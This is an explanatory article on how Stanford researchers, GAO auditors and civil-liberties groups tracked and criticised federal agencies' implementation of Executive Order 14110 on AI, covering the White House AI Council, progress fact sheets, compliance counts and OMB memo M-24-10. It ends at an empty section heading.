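# Outside tracking and criticism of how the White House AI Council carried out Executive Order 14110

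## The order, the council and the White House's account of progress

Executive Order 14110, a directive on making artificial intelligence (AI) safe and trustworthy, was the United States government's main policy on AI from 30 October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed it, until 20 January 2025, when President Donald Trump revoked it. The order gave federal agencies about 150 tasks, many with deadlines, and created a White House AI Council to coordinate the work. By October 2024 the White House was reporting that agencies had met every deadline so far.

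Outside the White House, researchers at Stanford University went through the order line by line, looking for public evidence that each task was finished. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit body, examined a selection of the tasks. Civil-liberties groups, companies, members of Congress and AI safety advocates argued about the results. Their findings are easy to mix up because an agency can finish a task without leaving public evidence, or finish it publicly but do it badly or without legal authority.

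### What a president can do by executive order

An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to the officials who run the executive branch. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a legal primer from Congress's research service, notes that neither the Constitution nor any statute gives the president a general power to issue executive orders. An order has the force of law only where the president uses a power granted by Article II of the Constitution or by Congress. A president can therefore tell the Secretary of Commerce to use an existing statute in a certain way by a certain date, but cannot write a new statute.

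The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) describes two further limits on executive orders. An order cannot draw more from the Treasury than Congress has appropriated, and any later president can amend or repeal it. For example, in 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in 2009.

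Section 13 of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) contained the usual disclaimers. Agencies were to carry out Biden's order "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations", and nobody gained a right to enforce it in court. Someone who found that an agency had missed a deadline could publicise the fact but could not sue under the order. The order's definition of "agency" left out independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, so its instructions to agencies did not bind them.

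The order's most contested provision required AI developers to submit reports. The administration relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense, but critics disputed whether the law authorized this requirement.

Some of the tasks produced a public document, such as a playbook for using AI in global development, while others required very little. For example, the Technology Modernization Board, which oversees a fund for upgrading government technology, had 30 days to "consider, as it deems appropriate" giving priority to AI projects. It could do that in one meeting without leaving a public record.

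### The council and the bodies that did the work

Section 12 of the order set up the White House AI Council inside the Executive Office of the President, the group of offices that serve the president directly. Its job was to coordinate agencies so that the government would develop and communicate AI policy effectively, engage with industry on it, and carry it out on time. That covered AI policy in general as well as the order's own tasks. The chair was the Deputy Chief of Staff for Policy, Bruce Reed.

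Section 12 names 28 council members besides the chair, any of whom could send a designee. Fourteen ran cabinet departments, every one except Interior. Another six headed bodies such as the National Science Foundation, the intelligence community and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding management guidance to agencies. The rest were mostly White House advisers, such as the national security adviser and the director of the Gender Policy Council, but also included the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Reed could invite others, including the heads of independent regulatory agencies, and could form subgroups.

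The order's short section on the council gives it no budget, no power to overrule an agency and no duty to publish anything. Any influence the council had came from its members' rank and from a chair who worked for the president. GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024) reports that, according to officials, the council met about every four to six weeks.

The agencies did the work under the order. Commerce collected the developers' reports, Homeland Security wrote safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, Labor wrote guidance for employers, and OMB wrote the rules for the government's own use of AI.

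Those rules are in OMB's memorandum M-24-10 of March 2024, which the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces OMB Policy* (2024) outlines. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to apply safeguards such as testing and monitoring to any AI that could affect people's rights or safety, or stop using it, unless their leaders justified an exception. Each agency also had to name a Chief AI Officer to oversee its use of AI, publish a fuller annual inventory of its AI uses, and tell the public about any waivers it granted.

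The Chief AI Officers have a separate council, which is easily confused with Reed's. The order required OMB to convene and chair it, with the director of the White House science office as vice chair. It deals with how agencies use AI in their own programs, except in national security systems. According to GAO, OMB first convened it on 12 December 2023. A question about how the Department of Veterans Affairs should test its own software belonged to this council. The White House AI Council had a wider remit that included what the government asked of private companies.

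### Five fact sheets

The White House reported publicly on its own progress. As successive rounds of deadlines came due, it released fact sheets, each with a statement about completion, a description of the main results and a table of activities.

The White House gave its first account of progress in January 2024, on a day when Reed was convening the council. It announced that agencies had reported finishing all the actions the order required within 90 days. Commerce had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers of the most powerful AI systems to report their safety test results, and had proposed a rule requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who train such systems. Nine agencies had sent Homeland Security assessments of AI's risks, covering every sector of critical infrastructure. The National Science Foundation had opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource,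 which gives researchers access to computing power, data and models.

Vice President Kamala Harris announced M-24-10 on 28 March. The White House reported at the same time that the 150-day actions were complete, and it promised to hire 100 AI professionals by the summer.

A month later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024) reported that agencies had completed every 180-day action on schedule, as they had the 90-, 120- and 150-day actions. They had also already hired more than 150 people. The results included a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, guidelines for the owners of critical infrastructure, and guidance on how discrimination law applies to AI in hiring and housing. Some entries listed as completed actions describe only early steps. The Department of Energy had "prepared convenings" for the following months, and the Department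 of Defense had "made progress" on a pilot that uses AI to find software flaws. Such entries may still satisfy the order if it only required the agency to start something, but readers have to check the order's wording to find out.

In June a White House spokesperson, Robyn Patterson, told the news site Axios that the administration had met every deadline so far at "record speed". The latest deadline, on 26 June, was for a Commerce Department report on how to authenticate content and detect fakes.

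The fourth fact sheet, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), followed on 26 July. Agencies reported that they had completed every 270-day action on schedule, as they had "every other task required to date". The fact sheet put hires at more than 200. The new commitment came from Apple, which signed a set of voluntary promises that Biden and Harris had obtained from 15 other companies before the order existed, so the fact sheets covered more than the order's tasks. It also listed a Commerce report on AI models whose weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, are widely available. Commerce had "prepared" the report and would release it soon, so the public could not yet verify that it was finished.

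On 30 October 2024, the order's first anniversary, the White House gave its final count in *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). It reported that agencies had "completed on schedule each action that the Executive Order tasked" for the year, "more than one hundred in all". Press reports, such as Axios' *AI executive order hits 1-year mark* (2024), repeated the figure in the same words.

The claim covers only the tasks due in the first year. The order also contained tasks with later deadlines and tasks with none. The longest deadline that GAO found was 540 days, which would have expired in April 2025. From January to July the White House relayed what agencies had reported about themselves, but in October it announced completion in its own name. In all five documents it introduced the table as a summary of "many of the activities" that agencies had completed, so it never presented any of the tables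 as a full list that readers could use to check a hundred actions.

### The case for the record

At its best, the White House's case is strong. Within a year, and without waiting for a new AI statute, it had departments with very different missions working to one calendar. Congress was moving much more slowly, and Axios judged in July 2024 that the executive branch was "in the driver's seat" on federal AI regulation. The White House also took a risk by claiming a perfect record, because the order is public and assigns its tasks to named officials, often with a deadline, so journalists and opponents could have found a missing report or rule.

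The results went beyond planning documents. According to the White House's October account, developers had told Commerce about their safety tests, their plans to train powerful models and the large computing clusters they owned. The new AI Safety Institute, a unit within Commerce, had signed agreements with two leading developers and begun testing major models before release. OMB had followed M-24-10, the first government-wide policy on managing the risks of federal AI, with a second memorandum on buying AI. The Department of Health and Human Services had finalized transparency requirements for predictive algorithms in certified health software and a civil rights rule requiring health care providers to take steps against discrimination when they use AI to support decisions about care.

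Hiring is the easiest part of the record to check against a target. The goal was to hire 100 people by the summer of 2024, and the reported total was over 150 in April, over 200 in July and over 250 in October. From July to October, the number of research teams with access to the National AI Research Resource rose from more than 80 to more than 150, in 34 states. By then, the United States had also sponsored a United Nations resolution on safe AI, which passed unanimously with China among its co-sponsors.

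Most of these figures count government output, such as rules, reports, hires and grants. They are good evidence that agencies were busy and carried out much of the order, but they are little help in judging whether a given safeguard worked. A total of "more than one hundred" also counts a binding rule the same as a board's duty to consider something.

### Revocation

In July 2024 Axios suggested that a Trump administration would find the order much harder to repeal if agencies finished most of the tasks first. Trump easily repealed the order itself on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, by signing Executive Order 14148, published in the Federal Register (2025) as "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions". It is mainly a list of 78 orders and memoranda, in which Executive Order 14110 is fifty-ninth. Its opening statement of purpose criticizes diversity programs,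 border policy and "climate extremism" but does not mention AI. Trump confirmed the revocation in a March letter to the Speaker of the House, which Congress printed with the order's full text as the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

Undoing agencies' work under the order took longer than revoking it. Trump told the directors of his domestic and economic policy councils to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. M-24-10 stayed in force for more than two months after the order was revoked, until OMB replaced it with M-25-21 in April 2025.

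Executive Order 14148 does not mention the White House AI Council, but it revoked all of Executive Order 14110, including section 12, which had created the council. The best outside confirmation that the council ended comes from two GAO reports. In September 2024, GAO listed seven bodies with a major role in overseeing federal AI, including the council. A year later, GAO's *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025) listed ten such groups and did not include the council.

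The White House AI Council probably ended with the order, since its legal basis was revoked and it is missing from GAO's list. An omission is weaker evidence than a notice of dissolution, and GAO's lists are not exhaustive, since neither includes the Chief AI Officers' council. But the White House science office gave GAO written comments on its findings in 2025 and was well placed to point out a surviving White House council.

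M-25-21 required OMB to convene the Chief AI Officers' council, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made it the "primary venue" for coordinating agencies' adoption of AI. At the time, MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, could find no information about the council's status or members, but by June 2026 it was active again. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, identified nine members, down from 17 under Biden, and found that the council's emphasis had moved from managing the risks of AI to getting agencies to use it faster.

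## How Stanford checked the order's 150 requirements

In late 2022, a year before Biden signed the order, three Stanford researchers looked for evidence that agencies had followed earlier instructions on AI. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) examined two executive orders from Trump's first term and the AI in Government Act of 2020, which together contained 45 requirements. The researchers could verify fewer than 40 percent as implemented. In their detailed results, the implemented share is lower, at roughly 27 percent. Agencies had missed the deadline for another 16 percent, and the researchers could not tell whether agencies had met the remaining 58 percent.

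Some of the missing work was important. Congress had set deadlines for the government's personnel office to create a job category for AI specialists and for OMB to issue guidance on buying and using AI, but neither had done so. The 2019 order also required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for regulating AI. Of the 41 agencies that probably had to comply, 36 (88 percent) had published no plan 18 months after the deadline. The Department of Energy published a plan with "None" written in every section.

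Lawrence and colleagues could not be certain which agencies needed a plan, because neither the order nor OMB listed them. When they asked a member of the committee responsible for deciding, they got no answer. They blamed the poor record partly on a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leaders, and partly on mandates too vague to follow or check.

### From one order to 150 rows

Biden's order was much more specific about who had to do what by when, which made it easier to track. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and two partner groups at the university published a tracker on 16 November 2023, 17 days after he signed the order. The tracker is a public spreadsheet with a row for each requirement. As in the earlier study, the researchers searched the order for instructions to a federal body, such as "shall publish" or "shall consider", and treated each as a separate task.

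Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) counts 150 requirements in the order and more than 50 federal bodies with main responsibility for them. The Executive Office of the President was responsible for 25 requirements and the Commerce Department for 24. Each row of its table quotes the order's wording and lists the responsible official, any other bodies that had to help, the policy area and the deadline.

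The researchers then sorted the requirements by type. They classed 72 percent as time-boxed, meaning the order gave a deadline. The other 42 were either open-ended, with no target date, or ongoing, with a continuing duty. Outsiders can check whether a report due on 28 January exists by that date, but an instruction to "prioritize" certain grants may never produce anything they can check. Under earlier AI orders, Stanford had been able to verify tasks with deadlines considerably more often than tasks without them. In Biden's order, 90 percent of the requirements on safety had deadlines, but only half of those on workers and on privacy did, so outsiders had a better chance of checking the safety work.

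Dividing the order into tasks takes judgment, and Stanford and the White House did it differently. Stanford gave one row to the program Homeland Security had to set up against AI-related theft of intellectual property, while the White House's April fact sheet listed it as three achievements. But in January, 29 actions on the White House fact sheet corresponded to 31 of Stanford's requirements. A White House total of "actions" therefore cannot be compared directly with a Stanford total of "requirements".

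The last three columns record each task's status according to the White House, the responsible agency, and evidence that outsiders could verify. The separate columns show where the White House and an agency disagree. In April 2024, for example, the White House reported that the Department of Energy had collaborated with companies on AI tools to address climate change. But the department's own announcement described plans to work more closely with energy companies during the rest of the year, so Stanford HAI marked the task as in progress in the other two columns.

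### How Stanford assigned a status

Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) explains the labels in the column for outside verification. "Implemented" means public evidence other than the White House's fact sheet is enough to show full implementation. "In progress" covers tasks that an agency has partly completed, tasks where the extent of progress is unclear, and tasks that need continuing action. "Not verifiably implemented" means the researchers found no conclusive evidence of full implementation.

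The National Science Foundation's pilot of the National AI Research Resource easily qualified as implemented because public sources other than the fact sheet confirmed its launch. The foundation announced the launch on 24 January 2024 and opened a website for the pilot, partners inside and outside government made their own announcements, and news outlets covered it.

The requirement on visas for AI experts was harder to classify. The order required the State Department and Homeland Security to speed up visa processing and keep enough appointments available. State had started a pilot for renewing visas inside the United States, which satisfied the first part. The second part was a continuing duty, so Stanford marked the requirement as in progress.

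The White House said in its fact sheet that the Department of Transportation had set up a Cross-Modal Executive Working Group and had directed several councils and committees to advise on the safe use of AI in transportation. Stanford found nothing specific about either step beyond the fact sheet, so it marked the department's task as not verifiably implemented.

Many other rows required judgment, and the researchers were not equally strict in all of them. Homeland Security had to publish a multilingual guide to working in the United States. It put a clear guide on AI.gov, but Stanford HAI kept the task marked as in progress because the page had no apparent way to switch languages. The Department of Labor had to publish principles for employers that covered at least the risk of job displacement. Stanford accepted a set of questions and answers for federal contractors as full implementation,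 though it noted that the document did not mention displacement. Two other rows are labeled "Implemented" even though the researchers' notes describe the tasks as still in progress. A few rows could reasonably be rated higher or lower, so small differences between Stanford's percentages mean little.

### The count at 90 days

Stanford first checked the claims in the White House's January 2024 fact sheet against evidence available by 8 February, and published the results later that month. According to MeriTalk, the fact sheet listed nearly 30 completed directives, including three finished early and seven that had no deadline.

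| Stanford's status | 21 requirements due by day 90 | 10 other requirements on the fact sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented | 11 (52%) | 4 |
| In progress | 8 (38%) | 5 |
| Not verifiably implemented | 2 (10%) | 1 |

Stanford HAI published two different figures based on the middle column. In February, it added the 11 implemented requirements to the 8 in progress and reported confirmed progress on 19 of 21, or 90 percent. *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, a later summary, counts only the 11 and reports that researchers could confirm implementation of 52 percent. Both figures are correct, but the 52 percent figure is the right comparison for the White House's claim because the White House had claimed completion.

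Still, the other 48 percent included tasks that agencies were carrying out or may have finished. Stanford marked some tasks as in progress partly because the order required continuing work. Commerce, for example, had to keep collecting reports from AI developers, though it had also not disclosed which companies had to file them. In other cases the White House and Stanford seem to have read the task differently. Defense had 120 days to sign a contract with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine for a study of AI and biological risks, and the White House reported in March that it had done so. By the end of April the academies' website showed them forming a committee for such a study, which suggests that a contract existed, but Stanford still listed the requirement as in progress.

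The researchers were more impressed by the government than the 52 percent suggests. They called its openness a significant improvement on earlier AI orders and pointed to the foundation's pilot and the creation of a special hiring authority for AI specialists. They also found early work on eight requirements that the fact sheet omitted.

### The count at 180 days

By day 180, at the end of April 2024, Stanford could confirm the implementation of 49 (71 percent) of the 69 requirements that were due and that the White House claimed were complete. Stanford HAI does not say how many of the other 20 were still in progress and how many it could not verify.

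The 69 appear to be a running total, since 21 requirements were due by day 90 and another 48 in the following 90 days. If none of the first 11 lost its verified status, Stanford verified between 28 and 38 of the 48 newer requirements. That is at least 58 percent, somewhat better than in the first round. One likely reason is that many of the newer requirements produced a public document, such as the Treasury's report on cybersecurity in banking or the framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA.

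The spreadsheet also shows a gap in the White House's account that isn't visible in the percentages. The State Department had 180 days to establish a program to attract AI experts from overseas, as far as law and funding allowed. In April the White House announced that agencies had completed every 180-day action. A month later Stanford HAI had found no statement about this program from either the White House or the department, so the general announcement was the only sign that the work had been done.

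### Why an unverified task may still be finished

Two reports on AI and jobs show how much a task's status could depend on publication. The order told the president's Council of Economic Advisers to report on how AI affects the labor market, and the Department of Labor to report on how well agencies could support workers who lose their jobs to AI. Both reports were due to the president on the same day, and the order did not require anyone to publish them. The economic advisers included a chapter on the subject in their published annual report, and Stanford marked their task as implemented. The White House said that Labor had submitted its report too, but Stanford found no independent evidence of this and marked the task as not verifiably implemented, though Labor may have done exactly what the order asked.

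Tasks that required an agency only to "consider" something were even harder to confirm. The State Department had 120 days to consider new criteria for a list of skills that affects whether some exchange visitors must return home for two years. Officials could have met that requirement by discussing the idea and deciding against it.

Stanford could also overlook evidence. One row covers an instruction for Homeland Security to clarify and modernize visa routes for people of extraordinary ability, holders of advanced degrees and startup founders. The researchers recorded no statement from the department and marked the task as not verifiably implemented. Three rows down, under a more general instruction, they quoted the department's statement on its website that it had "clarified and modernized" policies for those same groups. They accepted this as proof that the general task was done but did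 not apply it to the specific one.

Stanford HAI accepted that full disclosure could endanger national security. For example, agencies had to assess how AI could make power grids, pipelines and other critical infrastructure more vulnerable, and Homeland Security did not release the details. Even a list of the agencies that had not finished their assessments could reveal which ones were unprepared. The researchers made a similar allowance for the information that developers gave Commerce. They also thought the order's short deadlines were a reasonable excuse for some gaps.

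But agencies could show that they had done sensitive work without publishing all of it. In April 2024, Energy published a summary of the risks to energy infrastructure, which Stanford accepted as that department's share of the work. Homeland Security released selected findings from its report to the president on AI and weapons of mass destruction, and Stanford marked that task as implemented on that basis. Transportation could probably have published a page about its working group without harming security.

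The government also made checking harder. Under earlier AI orders, AI.gov had collected information on what different agencies were doing. By February 2024 that record was gone, and the White House was using the site mainly to recruit AI specialists and gather public comments on draft rules. Anyone who wanted to track progress on the order had to search dozens of agency sites, some of which had not changed in years.

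### Chief AI Officers, plans and budgets across 266 agencies

Most rows in the tracker concern one or two agencies, but the rules in M-24-10 applied to nearly the whole government, and Stanford examined these separately. In *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) searched for evidence from 266 agencies and subagencies as of 20 October 2024. They checked agency websites and AI.gov, ran ordinary web searches, and interviewed several Chief AI Officers anonymously.

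Only 80 of the 266 agencies (30 percent) had publicly named a Chief AI Officer, though 33 of the 35 largest had. The problem is probably smaller than the overall share suggests, because M-24-10 required agencies to name their officer to OMB but did not clearly require them to tell the public, and it was unclear whether each subagency needed its own officer.

Of the 80 named officers, 71 (89 percent) already had another senior job, most often as chief information officer. M-24-10 allowed this if the person had significant expertise in AI. Some interviewees defended the arrangement as practical because agencies had little time and no new money, and a small agency might not have enough work for a full-time officer. Officers at larger agencies saw more value in a dedicated post. Only the Justice Department had appointed someone from outside government, a professor of computer science. One officer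 thought the Chief AI Officers' council knew too little about AI.

Agencies did better at publishing plans to comply with M-24-10. Thirty of the 35 largest (86 percent) had published a plan or a statement that they did not use AI covered by the memo, though eight did so after the September deadline. Wang and colleagues compare this with the 12 percent that published plans under the 2019 order. Compliance did improve, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the 2019 order's plans dealt with regulating other people's AI rather than an agency's own use, and the 12 percent figure was not limited to the largest agencies. When the researchers widened the 2024 count and let a department's plan cover its subagencies, the share fell to about 65 percent, still far above 12.

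Most agencies that published actual plans did not specify safeguards for generative AI. Of the 42 that did publish one, 25 reported developing internal guidance on generative AI, 14 specified safeguards for it, and only 9 explained how those safeguards worked.

Money for AI work was scarce. In their budget requests for fiscal year 2025, 94 of the 266 agencies discussed AI activities, and 60 listed them as a separate item. Defense asked for $435 million for its chief AI office, which it had created before the order. Elsewhere, the average request to run a Chief AI Officer's office was $270,000, and the agencies that asked for staff requested one to nine people. Commerce described AI governance as "broadly unfunded" in its plan. These requests are weaker evidence than the missing plans or officers, because agencies could pay for AI work from their general technology budgets and some had prepared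 their requests before OMB issued M-24-10 in late March 2024.

Some central record-keeping had returned by then. AI.gov again listed officers and plans, but for only 69 agencies.

### What the counts leave out

Like the White House's total, Stanford's percentages give every requirement the same weight, so they could be high even if the most important tasks were not done. Commerce's task of making AI developers report on their most powerful models counts the same as the Small Business Administration's task of favoring AI in a prize competition. Stanford HAI acknowledged at the launch that requirements "vary greatly in terms of their scale and complexity".

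The tracker also stops too early to test the White House's final claim of "more than one hundred" completed actions. Stanford HAI last updated the statuses on 18 June 2024, before the large rounds of deadlines in July and October, and closed the tracker after Trump revoked the order. Stanford counted about 101 requirements due within the first year, which fits the White House's figure, but the 180-day check covered 69 of them. For most of the other 30 or so, the tracker has no independent assessment of whether the agency finished.

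Some of the researchers also had ties to the government. Daniel Ho, who worked on the 2023 study, the tracker's analyses and the white paper, sat on the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president. The committee had recommended creating Chief AI Officers, so the white paper assessed an idea that Ho had helped to promote. Ho was also a public member of the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that commissions research on government procedure. The conference was a partner in the white paper, and one of its attorneys co-wrote it, although the paper carries a disclaimer that its views are not the conference's. Fei-Fei Li, HAI's co-director, joined Homeland Security's AI safety board, whose creation was one of the tasks Stanford marked as implemented.

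These ties gave the researchers some reason to want the order to succeed, and they had called it "worth celebrating" when Biden signed it. They still published figures well below the perfect record the White House reported. Their spreadsheet gives the evidence for each status, so readers can check most of their judgments. One exception is the AI task force at the Department of Health and Human Services, which Stanford confirmed partly through its own contacts with the department.

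## Whether finished tasks were done well: federal audits and civil-liberties criticism

Unlike Stanford's researchers, who relied mainly on public sources, GAO's auditors received internal documents from agencies and answers from officials. GAO published two reports on the order in late 2024. In the September report, GAO found that agencies had finished all 13 tasks it reviewed. The December report covers agencies' assessments of AI's risks to critical infrastructure. Agencies had finished those too, but GAO found gaps in every one.

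### Thirteen tasks, all "fully implemented"

For the September report, GAO chose tasks that were due by the end of March 2024, affected AI management or hiring across the government, and had clear deliverables. The tasks included issuing M-24-10, convening the Chief AI Officers' council and writing guidance on pay for AI specialists. GAO called a task "fully implemented" if the agency's evidence satisfied every part of it.

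These criteria made the tasks easy to audit, but they also favored tasks that agencies were likely to have finished. All 13 came from the parts of the order about the government's own management of AI, its hiring, and the council, and none came from the sections on AI safety, workers or civil rights. The completion of all 13 is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the order's roughly 150 tasks.

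An agency could also get full credit for late work. The General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's purchasing, had until January 2024 to issue a framework for speeding up security approval of AI products, but issued it on 27 June. By GAO's dates, the final version of at least one 90-day action that the White House had reported as finished was therefore five months late.

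GAO could check some tasks that leave no public record. Officials told GAO that, at two meetings in November 2023, the Technology Modernization Board had verbally considered giving priority to AI projects. The board then went further than the order required by inviting proposals, and six agencies had submitted them by June 2024.

One of the 13 tasks was creating the White House AI Council. GAO marked it complete because the council came into existence when Biden signed the order. Officials said the council met every four to six weeks, but GAO cites no agendas, attendance lists or decisions. GAO concluded that the government was "better positioned" to coordinate its AI work, but it did not measure whether coordination had improved. That would have required examples of the council's work, such as settling a dispute between agencies or fixing problems with a task.

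### Seventeen risk assessments with the same gaps

Nine agencies had 90 days, until 29 January 2024, to send Homeland Security their assessments of AI's risks to critical infrastructure. They also had to identify ways to reduce the risks, and to repeat this every year. GAO's *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024) examines all 17 assessments, one for each of 16 sectors and one for a subsector. The agencies had submitted all of them, as the White House said in January.

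GAO then scored the assessments on six activities that it had drawn from federal guidance on assessing risk.

| Activity | Result across the 17 assessments |
|---|---|
| Explain the method | 15 fully, 2 partly |
| Identify uses of AI in the sector | 17 fully |
| Identify potential risks | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | None fully |
| Identify ways to reduce risks | 16 fully, 1 not at all |
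| Match those measures to particular risks | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

The level of risk depends on how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. Most of the assessments described possible harms, but only one estimated how likely they were. The other 16 gave officials little basis for deciding which risks to address first. One assessment mentioned "multiple strategies" for keeping networks reliable without naming any of them. GAO does not identify the sectors because the information could be sensitive, so the public cannot tell which assessments were weakest.

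The agencies told GAO that 90 days was too short, and most said that AI was changing quickly and that they had little data on how their sectors used it. Most had also followed a Homeland Security template that left out the likelihood of each risk, the level of risk, and a match between risks and remedies. These are the three activities on which no assessment got full marks. The template probably explains why nine agencies left out the same things, and much of the responsibility therefore lies with Homeland Security, which was coordinating them.

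GAO's standard was also more demanding than the order, which required agencies to evaluate potential risks but did not list the six activities. An agency could therefore comply with the order without meeting GAO's standard. The quality of the assessments still mattered, because Homeland Security drew on them for the safety guidelines it gave infrastructure owners in April 2024.

Homeland Security agreed with GAO's recommendation to fix the guidance quickly. It had already issued a better template in August 2024, but GAO found that the template still did not fully cover likelihood or level of risk. The department promised further guidance by 31 March 2025, two months after the next assessments were due. Trump revoked the order before either date.

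In its latest update, GAO lists the recommendation as open. Homeland Security told GAO that the Trump administration had paused a related 2024 memorandum on protecting infrastructure while reviewing federal policy. As of February 2026, the department expected to finish the work by 31 March 2027, more than three years after agencies submitted the first assessments.

### What civil-liberties groups welcomed

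Civil-liberties groups focused on OMB's rules in M-24-10. OMB published a draft two days after Biden signed the order and received more than 200 comments. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights nonprofit, supported the main safeguards. CDT (2023) said requirements such as public notice, checks for unequal effects on different groups, and consultation with affected people were "essential" to the order's principles.

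Advocacy groups also welcomed the final version, issued in March 2024. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights is a coalition of more than 240 national organizations. In its *OMB Guidance Is Major Milestone in Advancing Equitable, Civil Rights Informed Future* (2024), its president, Maya Wiley, welcomed the inclusion of the civil rights community's priorities and promised to monitor how agencies carried them out. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) had campaigned for agencies to assess AI's impact before using it. Its *OMB Finalizes Long-Awaited Guidance on Federal AI Use* (2024) describes the rules as going further than most American regulation of AI.

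Most of the groups' objections were about ways agencies could avoid these safeguards. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, told Federal News Network that M-24-10 was one of the most robust frameworks for federal AI but had "major loopholes".

### The national-security exemption

M-24-10 exempts AI used as part of a national security system. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected that intelligence agencies were using AI to help decide whom to watch, whom to put on watchlists and even whom to target with lethal weapons. Before OMB finished the rules, CDT's *Priorities for Office of Management and Budget Memorandum on Agency Use* (2024) set out joint requests from nine groups, which wanted OMB to reconsider the exemption, especially for "dual-use" systems that serve both national security and ordinary purposes. Some commenters feared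 that immigration or law enforcement agencies would claim a minor national security purpose to escape the rules.

OMB kept the exemption. Its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), which responds to the comments, explains that Biden's order itself excluded these systems from M-24-10 and promised a separate memorandum on them. OMB added that federal law limits which systems an agency can label as national security systems. The first point is a good defense of OMB, which could not override the order it was carrying out, but the objection still applies to the order. The second is weaker, because outsiders have little chance of checking how an agency applies the label to a secret or sensitive system.

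In July 2024 the Brennan Center (2024) published a letter from civil-society organizations to the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and to Reed, the council's chair. The organizations called M-24-10 "important progress" but complained that the public knew little about AI at agencies such as the FBI, Homeland Security and the CIA.

Biden issued the promised memorandum in October 2024, with a framework of safeguards. According to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, the framework banned some uses of AI and set minimum practices for managing risk in national security systems. The Trump administration's later memorandum, NSPM-11, has no such framework.

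### Waivers and other ways out

An agency covered by M-24-10 could still avoid the safeguards. Its Chief AI Officer could waive a requirement if following it would increase overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The agency could also decide that a particular use did not affect rights or safety enough for the safeguards to apply. The Brennan Center (2024) objected that nobody outside the agency had to review either decision. It wanted OMB to be able to challenge these decisions and to allow exemptions only in "truly exceptional circumstances".

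In response to comments, OMB changed its waiver rules to require Chief AI Officers to certify every year that each waiver was still justified, and to publish a summary of each one with the reasons for it. The ACLU welcomed the added transparency. But the officials who certified the waivers were the same ones who could grant them, and the change gave no one else a duty to review them.

EPIC also objected to the test for deciding which uses needed safeguards. M-24-10 covered AI whose output was a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on people. EPIC wanted a broader test, because an agency could say that AI only informed an employee's decision. Other commenters thought OMB's definitions were already too broad. OMB added some uses to its lists of those presumed to need safeguards, including biometric identification of suspects, and removed others.

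Other commenters wanted OMB to ban certain uses, such as predictive policing and emotion recognition. OMB refused, saying that agencies already had to avoid AI whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks. Under that rule, the agency that wants to use a system decides whether its benefits outweigh its risks.

Agencies could also ask for more time. According to *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*, a post by the AI auditing company BABL AI, OMB granted year-long extensions for 206 uses. The agencies' reasons included difficulties with independent evaluations and impact assessments. Unlike waivers, these extensions needed approval from outside the agency. But they also pushed the deadline for safeguards on many of the most sensitive uses past the order's revocation.

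### Thin disclosure

The groups' third complaint was that agencies told the public too little. The Brennan Center's *Comments Submitted to the Office of Management and Budget on Draft Guidance* asked OMB to oversee agencies' decisions to leave information out of their AI use case inventories. Other groups wanted agencies to publish source code and training data. OMB began requiring agencies to share AI code written specially for them, with exceptions, but rejected stricter disclosure rules. It said existing law restricted what agencies could publish, including classified material, personal data and sensitive law enforcement information. Companies pressed for less disclosure, warning that documenting their training data could expose trade secrets.

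*Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans* (Tobin-Miyaji, November 2024) reviewed 31 agencies' plans for complying with M-24-10. Tobin-Miyaji, a law fellow at EPIC, was pleased that many agencies had adopted a common framework for managing AI risks, but several plans did little more than repeat the memorandum. When asked what barriers to responsible AI use it had identified, the Securities and Exchange Commission said it planned to set up a working group to identify them.

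The existing inventories were not much more helpful. The State Department listed a tool, trained on 2.2 million labeled tweets, that detects "sentiment" in text, but did not explain how officials used the results. The Social Security Administration listed Insight, software that alerts staff to possible problems in disability decisions. Tobin-Miyaji found an inspector general's report in which 20 percent of surveyed users said Insight's alerts had accuracy problems, but the agency's compliance plan did not mention the tool.

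Tobin-Miyaji went too far in one case. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed an app that tracks veterans' phone use to monitor their mental health, and Tobin-Miyaji concluded that the department either did not realize the app affected rights or was hiding information. But the inventories then available had no question about whether a use affected rights, and the first ones with that question were due the following month.

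### The inventories before and after M-24-10

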